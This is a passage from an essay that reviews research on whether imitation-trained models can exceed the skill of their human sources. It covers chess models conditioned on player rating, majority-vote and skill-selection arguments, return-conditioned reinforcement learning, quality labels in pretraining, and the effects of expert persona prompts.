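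Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, about 500 points above the best players in the first model's data and 200 above the best in the second's. Another passage in the paper puts the first model nearer 1450. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 450 to 500 points above an opponent should score about 93–95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the rating of the best players in its data.

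Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the weakest model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%. The concentration of gains in a few positions fits the voting explanation, because a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make a blunder most other weak players would have avoided.

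Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less varied. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Stronger players presumably share more of their remaining weaknesses, and a vote can't remove shared weaknesses. In positions that came up often, the players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose.

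This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one. All three models ended up at about the same rating, so 1500 may have been close to the limit for a network of this size playing without a board. Some evidence suggests that the gains at lower ratings don't depend on this particular network. In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) say the work was inspired by Maia 1, a chess model of a different design. It learned from players rated 1100–1200 and consistently played at about 1500.

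In 2025, more than 143,000 people played Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, by voting on their moves, and drew. In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS quotes Carlsen as saying the crowd played "very, very sound chess" but perhaps not "the most enterprising options". On move five, 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and it was only 700 votes short of being played. The voters also had a forum and five coaches, including a grandmaster, so some of the skill came from a few strong players. Garry Kasparov had beaten a similar crowd in 1999.

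### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ C(101, m) × 0.6ᵐ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 51 to 101

which is about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

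When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, showed this with a network of about 54,500 invented facts, such as where someone died or who governs a place. The facts had the same structure as real ones from Wikidata but used fictional names, so a model could not already have learned them elsewhere. The researchers simulated sources who wrote paragraphs about these people and places. Each source had, for example, a 20% chance of knowing any given fact, and otherwise believed a false version that replaced the correct entity with another of the same type.

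After fine-tuning on ten million of these paragraphs, GPT-2, a small language model, answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, when its 100 sources each knew 20% of the facts. At temperature 1, models were about as accurate as their sources. The right answer could be the most common one even if only about 20 sources in 100 gave it, because the wrong answers were scattered among many alternatives. If each question had offered only two answers, the wrong one would almost always have been more common.

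Suppose that 1% of researchers have the right answer and the other 99% share one error. A plain imitator gives the right answer once in 100 attempts. At a temperature of 0.5 it does so about once in 10,000, and near zero it never does. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote, so here it suppresses the right answer. It also makes search less useful, since someone who can recognise a good answer might find it among a few hundred samples from the plain imitator but not among samples that are all the same. A low-temperature model would never follow up the odd reading that 950 of 1,000 researchers blamed on their instrument.

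*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured a milder case, with language models as the voters. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

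Even weakly related errors greatly reduce the value of a large crowd. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth only about ten independent ones. Researchers in a field share textbooks, methods and often supervisors, so their errors are probably related. A majority vote can do worse than the average voter, though according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the vote's error rate is never more than twice the average voter's.

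Exceptional research often resembles the case of the 1%, because a new idea usually starts with one person or a small group. If most of the field already agreed with it, there would be little left to discover. But much of a research project relies on skills that most competent researchers have, such as spotting a sign error or a missing control. Any of them may occasionally overlook one, and a vote should remove such lapses.

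### Learning each subject from its specialists

People tend to write about what they know, though so far we have assumed that every source is equally likely to write about every question. A model that has learned to continue text about contracts as lawyers do, and text about ciphers as cryptographers do, can therefore answer a wider range of questions than any one lawyer or cryptographer. Abreu and colleagues call this advantage skill selection, as distinct from skill denoising, in which a vote cancels errors.

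Suppose a chemist and a statistician are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text about their own field and the other wrote the rest, a model that simply imitates this text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, which is higher than either person's score and requires no change in temperature.

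Abreu and colleagues give a condition that must hold for this to happen with two sources, a and b. Let g(a | x) be the probability that text about question x came from a, and rₓ(a) the average reward a earns on it. Then, averaging over the test questions,

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Each source has to write relatively more about the questions it answers better. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for every question.

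In the proof, the model's reward on a question x is g(a | x) rₓ(a) + g(b | x) rₓ(b). The model beats a only if the average of g(b | x)(rₓ(b) − rₓ(a)) is positive, and it beats b only if the average of g(a | x)(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) is positive. Adding these two averages gives the expression in the theorem.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it includes only the sum. For example, if a is right 90% of the time on everything, b is right 50% of the time, and a wrote 90% of the text, the expression is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, but the model scores 86%, less than a. At temperature 1, selection can at most match the best source on each question. It therefore can't improve on a researcher who is better than everyone else at everything, though few researchers are the best outside their own specialty.

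Abreu and colleagues also tested selection on the invented facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each source different levels of accuracy in different areas, so that overall it knew 1% or 10% of the facts. A setting called α controlled how strictly sources kept to what they knew. At α = 1, a source was nine times as likely to write down a fact from an area where it was 90% accurate as from one where it was 10% accurate. At α = 0.8, it was about three times as likely.

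With enough sources and a high α, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. But the researchers introduced false beliefs into each source separately, so the errors probably differed from source to source, and voting may have contributed to the result. The experiment doesn't show how well selection works when nearly every source shares the same error.

In principle, a model can still learn the truth if the people who know it write enough. For the 1% to outvote the 99%, each of them would have to write more than 99 times as much about the question as each of the others. This is realistic in an established specialty, where most people never write about the subject. It is less likely at the time of a discovery, when the discoverer's competitors are specialists who also publish. Cunningham points out that a model can even end up worse than the average person if the people who talk most about a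 subject know least about it, as with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

A developer could try to work out which sources are reliable and give them more weight. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to do this when fine-tuning a language model, using only the identity of the person who supplied each answer and no ratings of quality. It treats each answer as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess, and estimates how expert each person is from how the answers fit. This makes sense when errors are random. But if 99% of people share an error, the 1% who are right will presumably look like the ones who are guessing. (Labels that record people's skill directly could avoid this problem.)

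### Combining what different people know

Abreu and colleagues' remaining category is skill generalisation, in which no source knows the answer but a model can work it out by combining what several of them know. They tested it with two-step questions such as "What is the award received by the screenwriter of this film?", where one source knew who wrote the film and another knew which award that person had won. The training data also contained 80,000 two-step facts, but both steps of each fact came from a single source's area.

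They expected the model to learn to chain facts because doing so is simpler than memorising every combination. Memorising the two-step examples would require storing 80,000 answers. Storing single facts and a general rule for chaining them would require only about 54,500 entries plus the rule, and would also let the model answer new combinations.

This worked only partly. A 1-billion-parameter model answered nearly all of the one-step questions correctly but only 34% of the two-step questions that crossed between sources, compared with 20% for a simple baseline. Rephrasing the one-step facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate answer first, it scored over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the intermediate answer turns the problem into selection, since each remaining question is one that some source could answer.

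Other experiments suggest that models often fail to learn a general rule for silent chaining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy (*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*). The models learned the individual facts well. When pre-training also included combined facts about a group of people, such as the birthday of someone's friend, models correctly answered up to 76% of new two-step questions about that group. They correctly answered only 1–2% of questions about people who had never appeared in a combined fact, whatever extra data the researchers added about the others.

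Zhang and Chen (2026) report a similar result in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions whose linking entity was missing from the two-step training examples. Zhang and Chen then designed a different network that answered such questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When it was trained on every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined. The training objective itself may therefore make it harder to learn to combine facts in this way.

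Much larger models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test in which models had to combine real facts without writing out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. In practice, a model can usually write out its reasoning, so difficulty combining facts without doing so shouldn't prevent it from combining published findings.

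This matters because much good research combines what different specialists know. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their published findings to suggest fish oil as a treatment, which neither group had done. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* likewise interprets the chess result as a way of extracting collective human knowledge. It draws on the political scientist Scott Page, who argues that combining the views of diverse people who know less can work better than relying on very similar experts.

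A model trained on the literature of every field is well placed to make such connections, and no researcher has read nearly as much. But Swanson also had to notice that these two findings were worth combining. A million findings make about 500 billion pairs, almost all of them useless. In the experiments with two-step questions, the researchers chose the pair and the model only had to find the answer. Choosing the pair takes research taste, and a model that imitates ordinary researchers will tend to choose the same questions they do.

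### Which of these could produce exceptional research?

Generalisation is the most promising of the three, because it can produce answers that none of the sources had. Selection can give a model very broad knowledge, but mostly knowledge that some specialist already has. Denoising could make a large difference to a long project, where one mistake can ruin the result.

In the earlier example of a great project that takes eight good decisions, each of which 60% of researchers get right, a plain imitator succeeds in only 1.7% of attempts. At low temperature, the model takes the majority's choice each time and always gets all eight right. Imitation can reliably produce exceptional work in this case because most researchers get each individual decision right, even though few get all eight.

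But if only 40% of researchers get one of the eight decisions right and the rest all make the same mistake, the low-temperature model fails every time, while a plain imitator still succeeds in about 1.1% of attempts. Voting therefore helps with a great project only if it has no step at which most competent people would make the same mistake, and the most original projects probably have at least one.

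The voting argument is also weaker for written research, because temperature acts on one token at a time, not on whole ideas. Suppose 60% of researchers hold the right view but begin their explanations with three different words, 20% each, while the 40% who are wrong all begin with the same word. A low-temperature model will start with that word and may then continue with the wrong explanation. Zhang and colleagues' theory also assumes that every test situation could have appeared in training. This is already untrue in chess after about move 15, when most positions are unique and the model has to generalise from similar ones. Research problems vary much more, and Zhang and Malach say that extending the theory to composition or reasoning would mean giving up this assumption.

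These results also don't show that a model can invent a method that nobody in its data used. Zhang and colleagues say that the denoising effect is not evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond what a human expert could devise. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which is arguably what the best researchers do best.

Prediction alone could arguably lead to discovery, because people record things they don't understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) imagines a model that is trained on texts written before 1601 and has to predict the positions of Mars in Tycho Brahe's notebook. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that had found them would predict his next entry better. Training would therefore favour finding them, even though the only objective was to predict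 what a person wrote.

This argument shows that the knowledge of the people in the data isn't a strict upper limit on what a model can do. Cunningham makes a similar point and adds that the wording of a request could matter. A model asked where Venus will be on a certain date might give the answer contemporary astronomers would give, but the same model might use a pattern those astronomers had missed if it were asked to complete a record of where someone observed Venus.

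It is much less clear that ordinary training finds such laws in practice. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming humans by learning a pattern that people had missed. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, even though they predict the kind of data that the argument relies on. It also notes that AI systems have begun to do new mathematics. But those systems have usually had reward training as well, so they are weak evidence that predicting human text is enough.

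## Can a model be asked for the play of the strongest players?

Conditioning a model on skill requires training data labeled with each person's skill. Chess is the best test of this method. Elo ratings come from game results, so they measure skill much more directly than citations measure research ability. Lichess has published billions of games by players of every level, with both players' ratings. Researchers can also check how good each move was using chess engines, programs that play far better than any human.

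### What a label can change

An ideal imitator that receives a label follows Bayes' rule:

p(move | position, strong) = p(move | position) × p(strong | position, move) / p(strong | position)

The first factor on the right is the model's prediction without a label. Adding the label multiplies that prediction by how much more likely a player is to be strong, given that they chose this move.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 researchers followed up an odd reading. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are exceptional, and 12 of those 20 followed it up. Exceptional researchers are 2% of the group but 24% of those who followed up. Asking the model to imitate an exceptional researcher therefore multiplies the probability of following up by 12, from 5% to 60%. At low temperature, the model would then follow up every time instead of never.

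But the exceptional researchers also followed up exactly 60% of the time, so at temperature 1 the model makes their mistakes too. And since no probability can exceed 1, a label that applies to 2% of people can make a choice at most 50 times as likely. Conditioning only reweights what the model already represents, so a move with no chance of appearing without the label still has none with it.

Most chess moves are only weak evidence of a player's skill. In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025), Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues tried to sort chess players into eight rating groups. Their method picked the right group 32% of the time from one game and 86% from 20 games, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If a whole game is weak evidence, a strength label should hardly change the prediction for most single moves. The label presumably helps in the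 few positions where strong and weak players choose differently.

### Asking for 2500-rated play

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model that plays at a requested level. The researchers trained it on 91 million Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. They chose roughly equal numbers of games from each 100-point rating band.

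Each game began with labels for the two players' ratings. A separate label for every rating would have left few games for each, so the researchers blended two learned labels:

label for rating k = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

A request for a 2500 rating is therefore a blend of 20% weak and 80% strong. The blend also lets the model apply what it learns from 2450-rated players to a request for 2500. Allie learned to predict the next move, how long the player would think about it, and who would win the game.

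Four versions of Allie and the older Maia models played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows the rating each version of Allie achieved against opponents rated about 2500.

| Version | How it chose its moves | Rating achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Drew from its predictions for a player of the opponent's rating | 2136 |
| Greedy | Always took the most probable move for a 2500-rated player | 2260 |
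| Fixed search | Looked ahead through 50 simulated continuations per move | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | Averaged 50 continuations, with more where a person would think longer | 2528 |

The plain version worked well for ordinary players and was roughly even with opponents rated below 2100. But against players above 2400 it scored only 11.1%, the expected Elo score for a player about 360 points weaker. It lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. Always choosing the most probable move helped, as expected from the voting argument, but this greedy version still lost 75% of its games against players above 2400.

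Search closed the gap by simulating continuations with Allie's own predictions of human moves and preferring moves that led to positions Allie rated as likely wins. Allie had learned to rate positions only from the results of human games. The adaptive version did 210 points better than the fixed version with the same amount of computing, so even the predicted thinking times were useful.

Human games therefore contained enough information for 2500-level play, although the label and low temperature could not produce it. (A Lichess rating of 2500 puts a player in the top 0.4% of the site's users, but is not equivalent to an official rating of 2500.) However, search goes beyond plain imitation. It depends on estimating the chance of winning, which is fairly easy to learn in chess because every game has a clear result. A research system would need a similar estimate of a half-finished project's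 chance of success.

### Better predictions of strong players

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues thought Allie needed more data, because doubling the model's size raised the share of human moves it predicted by only 0.3 percentage points. But in *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did better with Maia-3, a model less than a quarter as large. Maia-3 has a separate token for each of the board's 64 squares, whereas Allie reads a game as a list of moves. They also resampled the training games so that 22 rating bands appeared equally often.

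Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search. Its largest gains, up to about 5 percentage points over earlier models without search, were for very strong players. Some of the improvement may come from training on more and newer games, but the gains suggest that Allie's difficulty with the strongest players was partly due to its design.

Monroe and colleagues explain why better models help most at high ratings. Weak players are too inconsistent for any model to predict very well, while strong players are more consistent but base their moves on more sophisticated reasoning, which gives a better model more to learn. Making the model larger improved its predictions several times as much for strong play as for weak play.

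A model can become much stronger without matching many more human moves, though. Adaptive search made Allie almost 400 points stronger against 2500-rated players, but raised its share of matching moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%. One reason is that a single blunder can lose a game. A player who blunders on 0.5% of moves gets through 40 moves without a blunder 82% of the time. For a player who blunders on 2% of moves, the figure is 45%, although the two players' moves may otherwise be identical. Monroe and colleagues tested how well Maia-3 predicts people's moves, but did not report how strongly it plays against them.

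Its predictions also stop improving near the very top. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested a smaller version of Maia-3 on games by strong players:

| Player's rating | Moves correctly predicted |
|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% |
| 2600–2700 | 62.8% |
| 2700–2800 | 62.9% |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% |
| 3000 and above | 61.1% |

Part of the problem is that Maia-3's training put all games rated above 2600 into one band, with no more data than any 100-point band below it. The model accepts any requested rating up to 5000, but its training data contains little that could teach it the difference between 2700 and 3200. In one position, raising the requested rating to 3200 cut the probability of its most likely move from 65% to 27%, a change that Carlson says the training data cannot support.

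The highest ratings also often belong to computers or to people using them. Accounts that Lichess identifies as bots or has flagged for cheating supplied between 76% and 98% of Carlson's raw data for ratings of 3000 and above. He removed these accounts before training and testing. A model trained on the highest-rated games without this filtering would mostly imitate chess engines.

Better labels would probably not be enough. Carlson gave a small additional model Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most probable, and trained it to adjust their probabilities. Accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated 3000 and above rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. A version trained on elite games without the engine's evaluations hardly improved on Maia-3's predictions. Maia-3's top five moves included the one chosen by players above 2500 about 95% of the time, but the model lacked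 the calculation needed to choose between them.

### Hidden ability and missing ability

A model can also play below the ability it has learned if the context suggests a weak player. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on the text of 16 million chess games, without the players' ratings. He then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The model had learned to estimate players' skill because this helped it predict the next move.

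Karvonen also calculated a "skill vector" by taking the model's average activity during 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average for 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector while the model played raised its win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% against the weakest level of Stockfish. But when each game started from a position reached by 20 random moves, the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

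He suggests that the random moves made the model predict as if both players were weak. The vector partly corrected this and brought out ability the model already had. Asking for more skill could do little in normal games, because the average training game was by players rated about 1690, already better than the model could play.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden ability in Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. Maia-2 receives each player's rating as one of 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected over a million positions in which the model blundered when asked for weak play but found the best move when asked for strong play.

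They first tested whether requesting a lower rating removed the model's chess knowledge. Simple classifiers detected 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece was under threat, from the model's internal activity. Their average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the requested rating. So when the model played like a beginner and made a move that ignored a threat, it usually still represented that threat internally.

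The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on activity at the highest setting, the share in the lowest band still reached 80.0%. Without retraining the model, they also strengthened the internal features linked to the relevant concept, which raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

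These gains are large, but they depended on the choice of positions, since the model could already find every one of these best moves at its highest setting. The researchers also trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on other concepts. In the highest band they reported, accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%. The experiment therefore shows that asking for weak play can hide ability, but it gives little reason to expect that asking for very strong play will create ability the model lacks.

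Allie falls between these cases. It could not play at 2500 level from a single prediction, but it had learned enough to reach that level with search. A model that fails when simply asked for strong play may still be capable of it, but search will help only if the model can evaluate positions accurately.

### Asking for a high score

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried a similar method with scores instead of ratings. They label each step of a recorded attempt with its return, the total reward still to come, and train a model to predict the action from the situation and the label. To use the model, they set the label to a high return and subtract each reward as it arrives before predicting the next action. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) pointed out that any attempt can serve as a demonstration once it is labeled by quality,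 because even a bad attempt shows how to get a low score.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) finds that the method works best when chance plays little part and the data already include good attempts, and concludes that it is unlikely to be a general solution. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, the model learns to imitate lucky attempts as if they were skilled ones. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling game in which the method fails even with unlimited data.

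Suppose a safe project always earns 3 points, while a risky one earns 10 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. If people choose each equally often, they average 2 points. A model trained on their choices and asked for 10 points will always choose the risky project, because only the risky project ever earned 10. It will then average 1 point, half as much as plain imitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem as favouring actions whose best outcomes are very good over actions that are good on average.

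An Elo rating is a more reliable label than the result of one game because luck mostly cancels out over many games. A single paper's citation count isn't averaged this way, so luck can affect it more. *You Can't Count on Luck* proposes grouping similar attempts and labeling each with its group's average return. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that the groups can still contain information about chance events that the model cannot reproduce. It proposes labels that leave out whatever the agent does not control.

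Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculated how much a model gains from imitating only successful attempts. Suppose that people choose action a with probability π(a), that it succeeds with probability Q(a), and that their average success rate is V. By Bayes' rule, the new model chooses a with probability π(a)Q(a)/V. For a single decision, its success rate rises by the fraction

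(variance of Q across people's choices) / V²

The gain is large when the choice strongly affects the chance of success. If following up the odd reading led to a discovery 20% of the time, and carrying on did so 1% of the time, the researchers who follow it up 5% of the time would succeed in 1.95% of cases. A model trained on their successes would follow it up 51% of the time and succeed in 10.7% of cases.

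Imitating only the successes hardly helps when the choice matters little. In Russo's example, people choose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the gain from always choosing the better option. Many decisions in a long research project may also change the chance of success only slightly.

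Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. The gambling example is consistent with this, because asking for 10 points makes 10 points more likely. The harm there comes from defining success as a rare high score when the goal is a good average.

Developers also have to decide how high a score to request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that too low a target may produce mediocre behaviour, while too high a target can take the model outside its training data. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally request more than the theoretical maximum to encourage the model to do as well as it can. This may work if the model treats an impossible request as a request for its best behaviour, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Maia-3, for example, responded erratically to a request for 3200.

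Even a sensible request may not lead to new actions. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) tested a Decision Transformer and found that it had limited ability to find better actions in a given situation than those in its data.

### Working out who is skilled

Many datasets record who did something but not how good they were. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, tried to infer skill from people's identities alone. Like *REALM*, a similar method for language models, theirs assumes that each person mixes the best policy with random choices:

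p(action | situation, person) = ρ × p*(action | situation) + (1 − ρ)/n

Here p* is the best policy, n is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the person's expertise, from 0 to 1. With 20 legal moves, one clearly best move and ρ = 0.8, a player makes the best move 81% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Expertise can vary with the situation, so someone may be good at endgames and bad at openings.

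The method estimates p* and each demonstrator's expertise together by finding the values that make the recorded actions most probable. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included chess endgames and robot control, and the resulting model could do better than the best demonstrator.

This method has the same weakness as *REALM* when most people share a mistake. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow for systematic mistakes. They treat each person's data as a mixture of good and bad behaviour in unknown proportions, and use the differences between people to separate the two.

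They tested this on simulated robots, with six demonstrators whose bad actions came from a partly trained controller. When the share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, the method classified over 99.9% of actions correctly. When the share ranged only from 5% to 15%, 43% to 79% of the actions it initially labelled good were actually good. Later training in the simulator raised this to 88% to 99.9%, but that stage used the inferred quality as a reward, so it was no longer plain imitation.

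Pan and colleagues also needed an expert to check a few examples, because the method can separate two kinds of behaviour but can't identify which is better. One example was enough in their tests. A developer who used the method on two rival schools of alignment research would need someone to judge which school was better, and if that person chose the wrong one, the model would learn to imitate it.

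## Does asking a language model for expert work produce it?

Research has no equivalent of a chess rating, so a developer who wants a language model to imitate the best researchers has to choose among weaker signs of quality:

- The author's name usually comes at the top of a paper, so a base model can learn to associate it with the text that follows. But it identifies a person, not a level of skill.
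- The venue, meaning the journal or conference, often appears there too. It reflects the opinions of a few reviewers.
- Citations and awards come years later and appear in other documents. The developer has to look them up and attach them to the paper.
- Upvotes on a forum post arrive quickly, but they measure what that forum's readers liked.
- Another AI model can rate any text at all, though only as well as it can recognise good work.

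A user can mention any of these in a prompt, but the request is most likely to work if many training documents began the same way. Few papers begin with their own citation count.

### How much luck a citation label selects

Suppose the logarithm of a paper's citations is the sum of its author's ability and luck, which are both normally distributed and each account for half the variance. This is close to what Janosov and colleagues found in the sciences. If the total has a standard deviation of 1, ability and luck each have a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

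About one paper in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the average. For a paper at that level, ability and luck each contribute 1.5 of the three standard deviations on average. Dividing 1.5 by 0.71 gives about 2.1 standard deviations of ability, a level that one researcher in 59 reaches. If everyone writes the same number of papers, only about 11% of such papers come from someone whose own ability is three standard deviations above average. With the split that Sinatra and colleagues found in physics, where differences between people explained 18% of the variance, the average author would be only at about the top 10% mark in ability.

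A model conditioned on very high citation counts would mostly imitate good researchers who were also lucky. Some of that luck is in hitting on a good idea, which may be visible in the text, but some is good timing or a fashionable topic.

If the label is instead the author's average over 20 papers, an author three standard deviations above the mean on that label has an expected ability 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. A label based on a whole career is therefore much better than one based on a single paper, although the lasting factor it measures may be partly reputation.

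### Training on text with quality labels

Developers have tried putting quality labels in the training text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) put a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then asked the model for "good" text. The labels were meant to avoid problems such as toxic language and leaked personal information, which have little to do with skill.

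Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, applied the idea to ability. They had an AI judge with 30 billion parameters rate documents for expertise, accuracy, educational value, style and efficiency, then put an overall label, from "low" to "high", before each one. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mixture in which only certain mathematics and code documents had labels. It averaged 48.7 across a range of tests, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same mixture without labels. On a test of competition mathematics, the model trained with labels scored 53.9, compared with 42.2 for the other model.

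The request itself seems to have mattered. In a related experiment, a model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one when the researchers left the label out at test time. A written critique outperformed a one-word label by 2.6 points on average. The gains were much smaller in fine-tuning, about 1 to 2 points. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning data is already good and varies less in quality.

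A label is less useful if the model hasn't trained with it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. At test time, they gave the model a suitable address for each task, often an invented one such as factquizmaster.com. This raised the average score of the model trained with addresses by 0.5 points, but that of one trained without them by only 0.1. The choice of address could matter more on a single test: the model scored 60.9% on common-sense questions with the address of a real trivia site, but 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

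An invented address worked even though nobody had written anything there, so the model must have generalised from the words in the name. This is encouraging for requests that no document in the data exactly matches, but it also means that the model responds to what a label suggests, not to a record of who is good.

How detailed a label needs to be is unclear. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores at the start of documents sped up training but coarse ones did not, while Cui and colleagues found five levels to be enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that training with labels can also make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading when the prompt is short.

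None of these labels comes close to identifying an exceptional researcher. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes one common score, which comes from a classifier trained on 450,000 web pages that Llama 3 rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. A clear textbook chapter would score very well, and so might a competent summary of someone else's discovery. The experiments show that labels can separate good text from bad, but a developer who wanted only the top 1% would need a judge that could tell it from the rest of the top 10%.

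### Telling a model that it is an expert

Most users can't change how a model was trained, so they tell it who to be. Researchers call an instruction such as "You are an expert in biology" a persona prompt.

Telling a model that it is an expert does little to improve its performance on questions with known answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona did not improve performance. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert personas with nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Performance improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. In the best case, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when the persona matched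 the subfield of each question. But when Gemma-2-27B was told that it was a very narrow specialist, it got significantly worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

Irrelevant details sometimes had larger effects than expertise. In the worst case, giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. This figure is for the most harmful name or colour, so it overstates the typical effect. Still, a favourite colour should hardly affect a model that is only inferring how skilled the writer is.

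Expert personas can also reduce accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. When told it was a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, though there is only one.

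The same personas raised scores for written answers by 0.65 on a ten-point scale for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues think personas help with format and tone but interfere with recall. They also compared each expert persona with random ones. For two models that had learned to reason from another model's worked solutions, any persona raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert was little or no better than a random one. Most of that gain must therefore have come from something other than the expertise in the prompt.

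Results on open-ended questions are more favourable, but mixed. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and another AI model marked the answers out of five. The best method of choosing a role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy and the overall average hardly changed. Roles slightly improved advice but made explanations worse.

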